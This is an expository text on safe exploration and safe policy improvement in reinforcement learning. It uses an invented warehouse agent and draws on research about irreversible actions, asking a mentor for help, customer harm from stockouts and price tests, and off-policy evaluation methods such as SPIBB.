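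Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quick to check. The agent plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. It first finds the best route home, then the best exploration policy that keeps this route open. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is δ-safe under the belief, though the agent may reject other safe ones. The method worked on grid maps of up to 50 by 100 cells.

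An agent needs to check that each step is safe even when it can return afterward. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a method that requires both safe steps and a way back, using a simulated rover on terrain with a crater and a hill. The rover explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. When the method ignored the need to return, the rover soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The method is an early example of learning within a safe set.

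All this depends on the initial belief. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that safe exploration usually requires beliefs that connect one state with another, so that the agent can learn about an action before trying it. A rover can judge the slope ahead from the ground it has crossed, but a warehouse agent that has never cancelled a supplier has much less evidence to use. If it assigns a 99 percent chance to a return that is in fact impossible, the cancellation passes the test. The test also ignores what happens before the agent returns, so a policy can count as safe even if it harms a customer along the way.

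### The case against trying everything

An agent without such a restriction faces worse than a slow recovery. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that an agent that explores enough to be sure of finding the best behaviour will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself. The argument for the strongest version runs as follows:

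1. The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still obtain from its present position.
2. The real environment offers no way to earn nearly the highest possible reward forever. This is the "No Heaven" assumption.
3. Suppose the agent gave up on some plan after a finite number of attempts, although the situation that allows it kept recurring. A computer could then calculate another environment, identical in everything the agent has seen, in which one more attempt brings the highest reward forever. There the agent would fall short of the best by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, which contradicts the first premise. So it must try every plan infinitely often.
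4. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a certain plan would destroy the agent with a probability of at least ε.
5. Each attempt at that plan multiplies the chance of survival by at most 1 − ε. Over infinitely many attempts, the chance falls to zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if the fourth premise stops being true, meaning it no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. The theorem applies to any event, so "destruction" could also mean a fire in the cold store.

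For a live operation, the first premise is the one to give up. A warehouse doesn't need an agent that would be optimal in every conceivable world, including worlds where repeated bankruptcy eventually leads to endless profit. The theorem also doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it doesn't cover agents that stop exploring when another trial isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step, or never. At the start, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt would lower its expected value to about 0.455 at most, so it keeps choosing the first action. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, because it may miss a better reward.

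The fifth step matters even if the agent eventually stops. If each trial independently has a probability p of causing permanent harm, the probability of at least one such harm in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 percent and 1,000 trials, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The ε-greedy agent in the warehouse places about 50 random orders a week, so at the same p its probability of causing permanent harm would reach 63 percent in 20 weeks and about 93 percent in a year.

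At 50 trials a week, keeping the yearly probability of harm below 1 percent would require a risk per trial below about 1 in 260,000. Live testing could not confirm a risk that low, because establishing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 780,000 trials without any harm, or 300 years. Evidence that an action is safe enough to repeat thousands of times therefore has to come from knowing how it works and how to undo it.

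The 63 percent figure assumes that the trials are independent. If there is instead a 0.1 percent chance that a hidden fault makes every larger order harmful, and otherwise none of them is, a thousand orders carry the same 0.1 percent risk as one. Earlier trials can also make later ones more harmful, as when a customer forgives the first stockout but not the third. The planner should therefore treat 63 percent as a first estimate and check how the trials are related before relying on it.

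### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action that looks best. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. The researchers tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and earned more than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. It can still walk into a trap when it chooses its own action, because it may draw the wrong conclusion about a state it has not seen.

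Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address that gap in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its overall chance is the product of the payoffs, as in the repeated-risk calculation. They define regret as the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. Averaging regret over rounds would hide a catastrophe, because one in a million rounds hardly changes the average. They instead want total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

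In general this is impossible. If the right action can differ from one small region of situations to the next, an agent that rarely asks must guess in most regions. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. They therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in ordinary problems without catastrophes. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

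The agent keeps a weight on each policy the mentor might be following and reduces the weights of those that predict the mentor's answers badly. It uses these weights to pick an action, which it takes if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to keep the weights accurate. Under these assumptions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T rounds, where n is the number of variables that describe a situation.

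The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change the state. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that it can, under similar assumptions. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an agent that takes the bad door loses reward in every later round. The agent's regret and number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), slower than T, so the average of each per round falls towards zero.

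With many variables, the share of decisions that lead to a question falls very slowly. Over a million decisions, again ignoring constants, this formula gives questions on about 3 percent of decisions with one variable and 53 percent with ten. A warehouse that places 1,000 orders a week takes 19 years to make a million decisions, and with ten variables a person would have to answer about 530 questions a week on average over that time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and it learns only from the mentor's answers. They expect that starting with past data, which most operations have, could greatly reduce the number of questions.

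A mentor may not be available when the agent has to decide. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow its existing policy and risk a loss of any size, or abstain and earn zero. They show that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent can do no better than always abstain. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops acting where results have been bad. Its average regret falls to zero if situations are drawn independently from the same distribution. In a warehouse, where ordering nothing would empty the shelves, abstaining has to mean placing the baseline policy's order, which is safe only if the baseline policy is.

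### Classifying the warehouse's actions

A manager can use these ideas without calculating any of the bounds. For each action, the manager writes down how the operation would recover, how long recovery would take, what undoing the action would cost, who would bear any harm and how soon the harm would show. Suppose the warehouse lets the agent act alone only if recovery takes at most four weeks and costs at most $500, any harm falls on the warehouse itself, and the harm shows within a week. The warehouse and the entries below are invented.

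| Action | Time to recover | Cost of undoing it | Who bears the harm | How soon it shows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 60 units of a fresh product instead of 40 | One week | Up to $80 in extra waste | Warehouse | By Sunday | Agent |
| Order 400 units of a product that sells 10 a week | 40 weeks | $2,000 in a clearance sale | Warehouse | After several weeks | Person |
| Cut a price by 5 percent for a week | A minute for the price, unknown for customers' expectations | 5 percent of the week's sales, perhaps more later | Warehouse | Days for sales, months for expectations | Person |
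| Cancel a supplier | Months, if ever | Unknown | Supplier, and customers who go short | At the next shortage | Person |
| Raise the cold store by 1°C, within the limit for its goods | One hour | A few dollars of electricity | Warehouse | Within minutes | Agent |

The two orders show why "ordering more" is too broad to classify as reversible or irreversible. The permission should name a product and a range of quantities. It should also limit the number of larger orders per week, because 1,000 of them could waste $80,000 and would not fit in the cold store. A limit of 50 a week would keep the extra waste to at most $4,000.

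The price cut may have lasting effects even if the old price is restored within a minute, because customers may have learned to wait for the next discount. Only field measurements can show how long that lasts. Until the manager has some, the entry is incomplete and a person decides. The manager can't count on reversing the supplier cancellation, because that requires someone else's consent. But if the contract allows the warehouse to withdraw the cancellation within 14 days, the action is reversible until day 14, and the manager should treat that day as the real decision date.

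A change to the cold store's setting counts as reversible only while the agent can still respond in time. In the turbine simulation, the reward still looked normal when no cut in fuel could prevent damage. A cold store can have the same problem if it keeps warming for an hour after the setting goes back down. The manager should therefore measure recovery time from the moment someone would notice the problem, and leave enough room below the temperature limit for the continued warming.

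When harm is slow to appear, more of it can build up before anyone notices. If the agent runs 50 trials a week and the harm takes 12 weeks to appear, the agent will run 600 trials before anyone has a reason to stop it. At a risk of 0.1 percent per trial, the probability of at least one permanent harm by then is 45 percent. An action with a slow effect therefore needs a low limit on the number of trials, even if each trial is inexpensive.

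Any action that fails the test, or that nobody has classified, goes to a person. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a useful step to take before that, in a controller for software agents that act on remembered information. If no action is certified as safe, the controller first looks for information that could settle the question. It defers, escalates or abstains only when no available check is informative enough. The warehouse could ask a supplier about reinstatement terms before referring the cancellation to a manager.

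The agent should also ask what the manager would order before it shows its own figure. Cohen and colleagues warn that people may avoid a dangerous action only because it is unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. A manager who would never have thought of ordering 400 units may still approve the order when it appears on a screen.

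## Field evidence on lasting damage

One entry in the warehouse's table, the effect of a price cut on what customers expect to pay later, can only come from field measurements. Marketing researchers have made similar measurements by comparing groups of customers who had different experiences and tracking their purchases, in some cases for more than a year. People designed these experiments and usually kept each treatment fixed, whereas a learning agent chooses its own treatments and keeps changing them. Much of the evidence still applies to learning agents, because a customer who finds an item out of stock does not know whether a person or a program placed the warehouse's order.

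Learning agents add a risk that these experiments did not have. An environment that developers assume is closed may be linked to live systems, so an action meant as practice can affect real customers.

### Stockouts and later orders

Anderson, Fitzsimons and Simester (2006), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts*, studied a mail-order catalogue that sold bedding and home accessories. Over five weeks, 22,921 customers ordered about 63,000 items, of which 22 percent were out of stock. The company eventually earned revenue on 62 percent of the out-of-stock items, compared with 86 percent of those in stock. Stockouts also reduced revenue from the rest of the order. The company earned revenue on 83 percent of the other items when a given item was in stock and on 71 percent when it was not, perhaps because a customer who can't get the sheets has less use for the pillowcases.

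Anderson and colleagues then tracked the same customers for 13 months. Those whose whole order had been out of stock bought about 22 percent fewer units than those whose whole order had been available, or 20 percent fewer if the model's coefficient of −0.22 is converted exactly. The effect persisted, with a coefficient of −0.34 in the first half of the period and −0.32 in the second. Both effects are larger than the one for the whole period, although one would expect the whole-period figure to fall between them, so the evidence that the effect persisted is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

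The stockout data are observational, and the best customers run into the most stockouts because they order the most items. A simple comparison therefore makes stockouts appear to increase later purchases, and an agent that learns from raw sales records could easily make the same error. Anderson and colleagues avoided it by using the share of each customer's items that was out of stock, and by adjusting for how recently, how often and how much the customer had bought before.

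The effect of a stockout on later purchases depended heavily on how the company responded. Each telephone operator used one of five scripts, and callers reached operators at random. When operators used the usual script, which simply said the item was out of stock, later purchases fell by about 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. When they offered 10 percent off to customers who were willing to wait, later purchases fell by about 42 percent on the exact conversion. Anderson and colleagues interpret the result as a drop of more than 50 percent, and suggest that the discount may have made the original price look unfair. The overall figure therefore partly reflects failed attempts at compensation, and a warehouse that simply reports a stockout might lose less.

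On average, a stockout cost the company $8.76 in profit on the missing item, $4.37 on the rest of the order and $9.56 over the following 13 months. A manager who looked only at the missing item would see 39 percent of the total. When Anderson and colleagues put these costs into the newsvendor formula, the company's best stockout rate fell from 20 percent to about 12. The formula already counts the lost margin on the missing item, so 14 percent may be fairer. Both figures are well below the company's actual rate of 22 percent.

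Older experiments gave mixed results. According to Anderson and colleagues, Charlton and Ehrenberg (1976) offered people a choice of made-up detergent brands at their homes for 24 weeks and withdrew the leading brand for two of those weeks. Sales returned to normal when it came back, but the researchers tracked sales for only one more week. When Motes and Castleberry (1985) partly repeated the experiment with real brands of potato chips, total sales recovered but the brands' market shares did not. The change in shares would matter a great deal to the supplier of the missing brand, but perhaps little to a warehouse that stocks several brands.

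More recently, Boston College described research by Dmitry Mitrofanov suggesting that warning shoppers when supply is low can reduce stockouts and help retailers keep customers.

### Listeners who hear more advertisements

Advertising provides the best evidence on how slowly harm can develop. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to groups that heard different numbers of audio ads, and kept each listener in the same group for up to 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. The groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average, compared with 3.6 under Pandora's usual policy.

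In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9 percent less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8 percent more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1 percent. About 40 percent of this loss came from people who did not listen at all that month.

The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. The early estimates imply that one additional ad per hour, an increase of about 28 percent, reduces listening by about 0.6 percent, while the final ones imply about 2 percent. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a small change and adjust their habits gradually. The experiment shows how slowly harm can build up, but not how long it would last if the extra ads stopped, because the groups kept their different ad loads until the end.

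More ads also led more listeners to pay for Pandora's ad-free service, and this gain may appear before the full loss in listening. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, in which researchers changed the ad load of more than seven million users over 18 months. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, while listening took more than a year. A review after six months would have shown nearly all of the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

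Google has studied a similar problem in its search engine. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that the effect during an experiment does not always predict the final effect after users have changed their behaviour. They examined "ads blindness", in which people become less inclined to click on ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness", and found that both depend on the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked before. After studies of this kind, Google cut the ad load on mobile searches by half.

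*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* also describes a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. The paper says that much of its method should work for other questions, such as how often people visit a website. A model like this could give a learning agent early warning of harm, but someone must first run long experiments to learn which short-term measurements predict it.

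### Customers who see the price fall

Customers also remember what they paid. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers on how people react when a retailer lowers the price of something they have already bought. One group received a catalogue with average discounts of 62 percent and the other a catalogue with average discounts of 34 percent, according to *Time*. Among customers who had previously paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed nearly 15 percent fewer orders than those who received the shallower ones, and 34 percent of them never ordered again, compared with 27 percent.

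The effect lasted for all 28 months of the experiment. Revenue from the most valuable customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, fell by an average of more than $90 per customer. The retailer's profit fell by about $155,000, or roughly $3 for each customer in the experiment. An average over all customers would have made the damage look minor, even though some of the retailer's best customers had left.

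Anderson and Simester obtained a similar result at a second company. According to the jewellery trade magazine JCK, 110,000 customers of a clothing retailer received a catalogue with average discounts of 45 percent, and orders fell by 4 percent. This effect is much smaller, so the 15 percent should not be used as a general estimate.

Time offers another explanation, that some customers see deep discounts as a sign of poor quality. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out alternative explanations, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to repair the damage. Refunding the price difference could satisfy a customer who feels cheated, but it would not reassure one who now thinks the product is inferior.

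In earlier work, Anderson and Simester ran three large field experiments on durable goods in a mail-order catalogue and found that deeper discounts increased later purchases by first-time customers but reduced them among established ones. If the two effects were equal in size and the groups equally large, the average effect would be zero, and an agent that measured only the average would have no reason to stop the deep discounts.

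Two other experiments isolated the effect of past prices by giving every group the same prices afterwards. In the first, at a supermarket chain in Chile, some stores offered 30 percent discounts for five weeks while others offered 10 percent, and then all offered 10 percent for another five weeks. According to Stanford GSB's *The Lingering Impact of Promotional Price Cuts*, customers who had seen the deeper discounts were 22 percent more likely to respond to the later ones. This increased sales, but some of the benefit went to competing products. It is also unclear whether people who respond more to discounts become less willing to pay full price.

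*Reference-Dependent Pricing* (Xu, 2026) used a similar design with more than 800 vending machines. Each machine had a randomly chosen price level for three to six months, then all the machines offered the same discounted prices. Past prices still affected demand in the second stage. However, the number of people visiting the machines dipped immediately after a price increase and then recovered. A one-week test would have overstated the effect on visits, so short tests do not always err in the same direction.

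### Price tests that customers discovered

In September 2000, members of an online forum about DVDs noticed that Amazon was showing them different prices for the same films. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*, one man had ordered *Titus* for $24.49. A week later the price was $26.24, but it fell to $22.74 when he deleted the files that identified him as a regular customer. Some customers concluded that Amazon was charging its most loyal buyers more.

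Amazon (2000) replied in a press statement that the prices did not depend on who the customer was. It had randomly varied the discounts between 20 and 40 percent on 68 titles over five days to measure the effect of lower prices on sales. The company called the test a mistake and refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10, about $21,000 in total. It promised that after any future price test, every buyer of a test item would automatically get the lowest test price. Founder Jeff Bezos told CBS News in *Sorry We Did It, Glad We Were Caught* that Amazon had not intended to tell customers about the test and that such episodes undermine trust.

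The refunds were cheap, but Amazon's statement contains no figures on what these customers bought later, so it doesn't show whether the test did lasting damage. The case does show that random assignment, though statistically fair, may seem unfair to the people who get the higher price. Customers could see their own prices but not that those prices had been assigned at random.

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, had a similar experience 25 years later. It bought the pricing software company Eversight in 2022 and began offering retailers price tests on individual items in 2023. According to Quartz, Instacart said it had limited the tests to ten retail partners. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes how 437 volunteers exposed the practice in September 2025. In five tests, the volunteers looked up the same products from the same store at the same time and compared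 screenshots of the prices.

Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published the findings on 9 December 2025, and Instacart announced on 22 December that it was ending the tests (PBS, *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item*, 2025). The company promised that families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores (PYMNTS, *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study*). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Instacart (Groundwork Collaborative, *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments*, 2025). Groundwork, one of the two advocacy groups, estimates that the practice could have cost a family as much as $1,200 a year, though this is not a measured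 loss.

An agent learning about prices can avoid this kind of protest by charging everyone the same price at any one time and changing the price weekly. But then some customers will see the price fall soon after they buy, the situation in which customers in Anderson and Simester's study stopped ordering. Amazon's refund promise addresses both problems, but the seller gives up all revenue above the lowest test price. If customers know about the refund in advance, they may also give less attention to the displayed price, and the test will then measure their reaction poorly.

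### When the harm lasts

Lasting harm seems most likely when customers have dealt with the seller before, notice the change and can easily buy elsewhere. Deep discounts drove away established customers but attracted new ones. In the stockout study, customers were less likely to cancel an out-of-stock item if it was one of the catalogue's own brands, which were not sold elsewhere. This pattern is inferred from a handful of companies, and no single experiment tested all of it. It suggests that the greatest risk to the warehouse is unsettling long-standing customers who already have another supplier. Contracts may hide the harm for a while, because customers who cannot leave will keep ordering as usual until their contracts end.

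A learning agent may antagonise more customers than a single test catalogue does, because it changes its actions more often. Suppose an agent picks one of three prices at random every Monday. Of the customers who buy at the highest price, two thirds will see a lower price the following week, and 99 percent will see one within four weeks. People who expect prices to move, as airline passengers do, may not mind. The experiments don't show how quickly customers of other businesses would get used to frequent price changes.

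The stockout effect also lasted at least 13 months and the price-cut effect at least 28, but researchers stopped measuring then, so customers may have returned later. Many companies stop much earlier. Goli and colleagues observe that many firms call an experiment "long-run" as soon as it reaches statistical significance, without waiting for customers' behaviour to settle. Designing and running the stockout study and collecting its data took more than two years, and Anderson and colleagues doubt that many firms have the patience for that.

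Publication bias could distort the evidence in either direction. Journals tend to prefer clear effects, which would make lasting harm look more common or more severe than it is. Companies have little reason to publish tests that drove customers away, which would hide some of the worst cases. The catalogue company in the stockout study agreed to take part only anonymously, and Pandora's management let researchers publish on condition that they did not discuss policy implications for the company. Reiley registered the Pandora experiment in a public registry two years after it ended (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Advertising*, 2018), so readers cannot use the entry to confirm which outcomes the researchers had planned to report. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the result, because the experiment covered 35 million listeners and the effect grew steadily for a year.

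Most businesses could not detect an effect of that size. The Pandora data imply that the standard deviation of listening time across individuals was about three times the average. If the warehouse compared two groups of 1,000 customers who varied as much, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 14 percent of the average. A 3 percent loss would be undetectable, and even a 20 percent loss could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

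Large platforms can measure the combined effect of many small trials by leaving some users out of all of them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) explains that companies such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep a "holdout" group that takes part in none. The warehouse could measure the combined effect of its price trials in a similar way, by keeping some customers on the baseline policy for a year or more. This would not work for stock levels, because all customers buy from the same stock.

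### What a weekly reward leaves out

Suppose a customer brings the warehouse $20 of profit a week. The agent reduces stock, and one of the customer's orders goes unfilled. The warehouse still ends the week $15 better off, even after the lost sale, because it spent less on storage and waste. If the customer then buys 4 percent less for 13 months, the estimate for the catalogue's usual script, the warehouse loses 0.04 × $20 × 56 weeks, or about $45. If the customer buys 20 percent less over the same period, the warehouse loses $224. An agent that maximises one week's profit counts only the $15 gain in both cases.

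A longer horizon helps only if it covers enough of the later loss. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the agent values the $45 loss at about $7 and still reduces the stock. With a factor of 0.99, the value is about $34 and the agent leaves the stock alone. Almost any horizon would cover the two to three hours that Lyft's ride-hailing market took to settle after a change, but a year of lost orders requires a much longer one.

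The agent also has to connect the loss with its cause. If the state contains only stock, deliveries and the time of year, the agent makes the same forecast for a customer who faced a stockout last month as for one who did not. The lost orders then look like random variation that could follow any action. The manager could add each customer's recent stockouts to the state, but the agent might need more than a year of data to learn how they affect later orders.

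A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed charge from the reward each time a stockout occurs. At the catalogue company the charge would be $9.56, the average loss of later profit, because the reward already reflects the loss on the current order. A warehouse with other products and customers would need its own estimate. Even a rough charge would work from the first week, and the manager could correct it as evidence comes in.

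Machines need similar treatment, but these customer studies give no figures for wear. Suppose the warehouse's cold store has a compressor that costs $30,000 and lasts for 100,000 starts, so each start causes $0.30 of wear. An agent adds 20 starts a day to use cheaper electricity. This saves $5 a day but causes $6 of wear, so the weekly reward rises by $35 while the warehouse loses $7 a week. If the compressor used to start 20 times a day, it will now last about seven years instead of 14. Charging the agent $0.30 per start would correct the reward if wear is proportional to the number of starts, which the manager would have to check with the manufacturer or in the maintenance records.

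## Testing a new policy on logged data before it acts

Once the reward includes penalties for stockouts and wear, the manager can recalculate it for past weeks and use the old records to judge a new policy before it places an order. If orders don't affect demand and the records capture all of it, the manager can replay past demand with the new policy. Otherwise the records show only what followed from the baseline policy's actions, and the manager has to estimate what the new policy would have earned, which is called off-policy evaluation. Safe policy improvement uses logged data to produce a new policy that, with a stated probability, is worse than the baseline by no more than a stated margin.

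### Reweighting past decisions

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which the baseline policy did something that the new policy would do more often. In a bandit problem, it estimates the new policy's average reward as

(1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ,

where n is the number of records, rᵢ is the reward in record i, xᵢ is the state, aᵢ is the action taken, pᵢ is the probability with which the baseline policy chose that action, and π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability with which the new policy would choose it.

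The fresh product from the earlier example earns $6 on each unit sold and loses $4 on each unit left over. Suppose customers want 20 units in slow weeks and 60 in busy ones, and the two are equally common. An order of 40 then earns $140 a week on average, and an order of 60 earns $160. The manager does not know these averages, but the baseline policy has ordered 60 at random in a tenth of weeks and 40 in the rest. The manager can use these records to estimate what a policy that chose each quantity half the time would earn. Each week with an order of 60 gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each week with an order of 40 gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If 100 weeks of records contain ten orders of 60, and both quantities earned their true averages, the estimate is $150 a week, which is correct.

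However, large weights make the estimate noisy. The log has about a 7 percent chance of containing 15 or more orders of 60 instead of the expected ten. With 15, the estimate rises to $186, even though the product and the policy have not changed.

The formula requires the probability pᵢ of every logged decision, but few operations record it. The decisions in the log must also vary. If the baseline policy always orders 40, the log has no weeks with an order of 60 to reweight. A model trained on a log with too little variation may learn to ignore the actions, as engineers found at one cooling plant. The warehouse can fix both problems by varying some orders at random, within the range it has classified as reversible, and recording the probability of each order. If an order of 60 wastes at most $80 more than an order of 40, placing one in a tenth of weeks costs at most $8 a week on average.

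In an MDP, actions change later states, so the weight for a sequence has to be the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the baseline policy chooses between two order quantities by tossing a coin, while the new policy always chooses the larger. The ratio is 2 for each week with the larger order, so a run of ten such weeks has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A run with any smaller order has a weight of zero. Each ten-week run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the new policy throughout. If the log covers 1,000 products for ten weeks each, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them matches and the new policy's estimated profit is zero. If exactly one product matches, the estimate depends on that product alone.

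*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a proof by Guo and colleagues that the amount of data importance sampling methods need grows exponentially with the horizon. These methods are therefore better suited to separate decisions, such as which results to show for each search, than to a season of connected orders.

### Deploying only above a lower bound

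An estimate of $150 does not justify deployment if it could easily be $40 too high. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore based the decision on a lower bound. The version that Laroche and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Train a new policy on the first part. Mix it with the baseline policy in several proportions, such as 30 percent new and 70 percent baseline, to obtain more cautious candidates.
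3. On the second part, estimate each candidate's performance by importance sampling and calculate a lower bound, a figure that its true performance exceeds with, say, 95 percent probability.
4. Take the candidate with the highest lower bound and deploy it if that bound is above the baseline policy's performance. Otherwise, keep the baseline policy.

The log is split because training favours actions that happened to do well in the first part. That luck does not carry over to the second part, so the held-out records give a fairer estimate of the new policy's performance.

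Suppose the warehouse holds out 10,000 product-weeks, and a candidate's weighted profit averages $104 with a standard deviation of $300, up from the usual $200 because of the weights. A bound based on Student's t-test subtracts 1.645 × 300/√10,000, or about $5, which leaves $99. The baseline policy earns $100, so the candidate fails. With 40,000 product-weeks and the same average, the bound is $101.50 and the candidate passes. The warehouse collects that many in 40 weeks. Both bounds assume that the products vary independently.

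The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few records have huge weights. Other bounds avoid this assumption but are wider, and Laroche and colleagues found one of them too conservative to be useful. Even with the t-test, they found the best compromise between safety and improvement at a confidence level of only 10 percent, which few managers would accept as a guarantee.

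*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) builds a similar test into the training of systems that rank search results. When a user enters a query, the deployed policy draws a ranking and records its probability, and the user's clicks provide the reward. A new policy learns from the same records without showing anything to users. After every query, the algorithm compares the lower bound on the new policy's average reward with the upper bound on the deployed policy's, and it switches only if the lower bound is at least as high. Suppose the deployed policy's average reward is 0.30 ± 0.01 and the new policy's is 0.33 ± 0.04. The lower bound of 0.29 is below the upper bound of 0.31, so the deployed policy stays in place. If more data narrow the new policy's margin to 0.015, its lower bound rises to 0.315 and it takes over.

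Switching to the new policy starts a new phase of exploration, because the new policy shows rankings that the old one rarely or never showed. Jagerman and colleagues acknowledge that companies already deploy new rankers after testing them on held-out data. Their method adds a proof of safety and a fast way to update the bounds from running totals. They report that the method never performed worse than the baseline policy in experiments on text classification and document retrieval, and that it collected more reward during training than purely offline or online methods.

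In *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) penalise a new ranker during training for departing from a trusted one, rather than accepting or rejecting it once it is finished. The penalty is strong when click data are scarce and weakens as they accumulate, so the method can make small improvements before there is enough evidence to replace the trusted ranker completely.

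### Copying the baseline policy where data are thin

SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, applies a similar idea to MDPs. It does not use importance weights. Instead, it builds a model of the operation from the log and changes the baseline policy only where the model rests on enough data. Laroche and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. For every state and action, count the records and estimate the average reward and the probabilities of the next states.
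2. Mark each combination of state and action that has fewer records than a chosen threshold.
3. Calculate the long-run value of each action in the estimated model, assuming that the agent follows the current policy afterwards. The first policy is the baseline.
4. In each state, copy the baseline policy's probability for every marked action. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
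5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the warehouse chooses among three order quantities, A, B and C, in one state. The threshold is 50 records, so only C is marked.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy's probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Records | 700 | 290 | 10 |
| Estimated value | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Greedy policy's probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB's probability | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

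According to these estimates, the baseline policy is worth 10.34, SPIBB 11.04 and the greedy policy 15. But the estimate for C is based on ten records. If C's true value is 5 and the other estimates are correct, the greedy policy earns 5. SPIBB earns 10.94, still more than the baseline policy's 10.24.

The threshold sets how much data an action needs, but it doesn't test whether the difference between two actions is larger than chance would produce. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the estimated difference of 1 between B and A has a standard error of about 0.7. With no prior reason to expect either action to be better, there is roughly an 8 percent chance that B is worse than A. SPIBB still moves all of A's probability to B, because both have passed the threshold.

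The guarantee states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is no more than ζ below the baseline policy's, where

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − (estimated improvement).

V is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, N the threshold, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second is the gain over the baseline policy within that model. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, but it also marks more actions and leaves less room for improvement. SPIBB becomes the greedy method when the threshold is zero and returns the baseline policy unchanged when the threshold is very high.

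For a fixed V, the allowance for errors grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), whereas the amount of data that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the horizon. But this approach depends on the model, and the theorem assumes a finite number of states, the Markov property and a log produced by the baseline policy.

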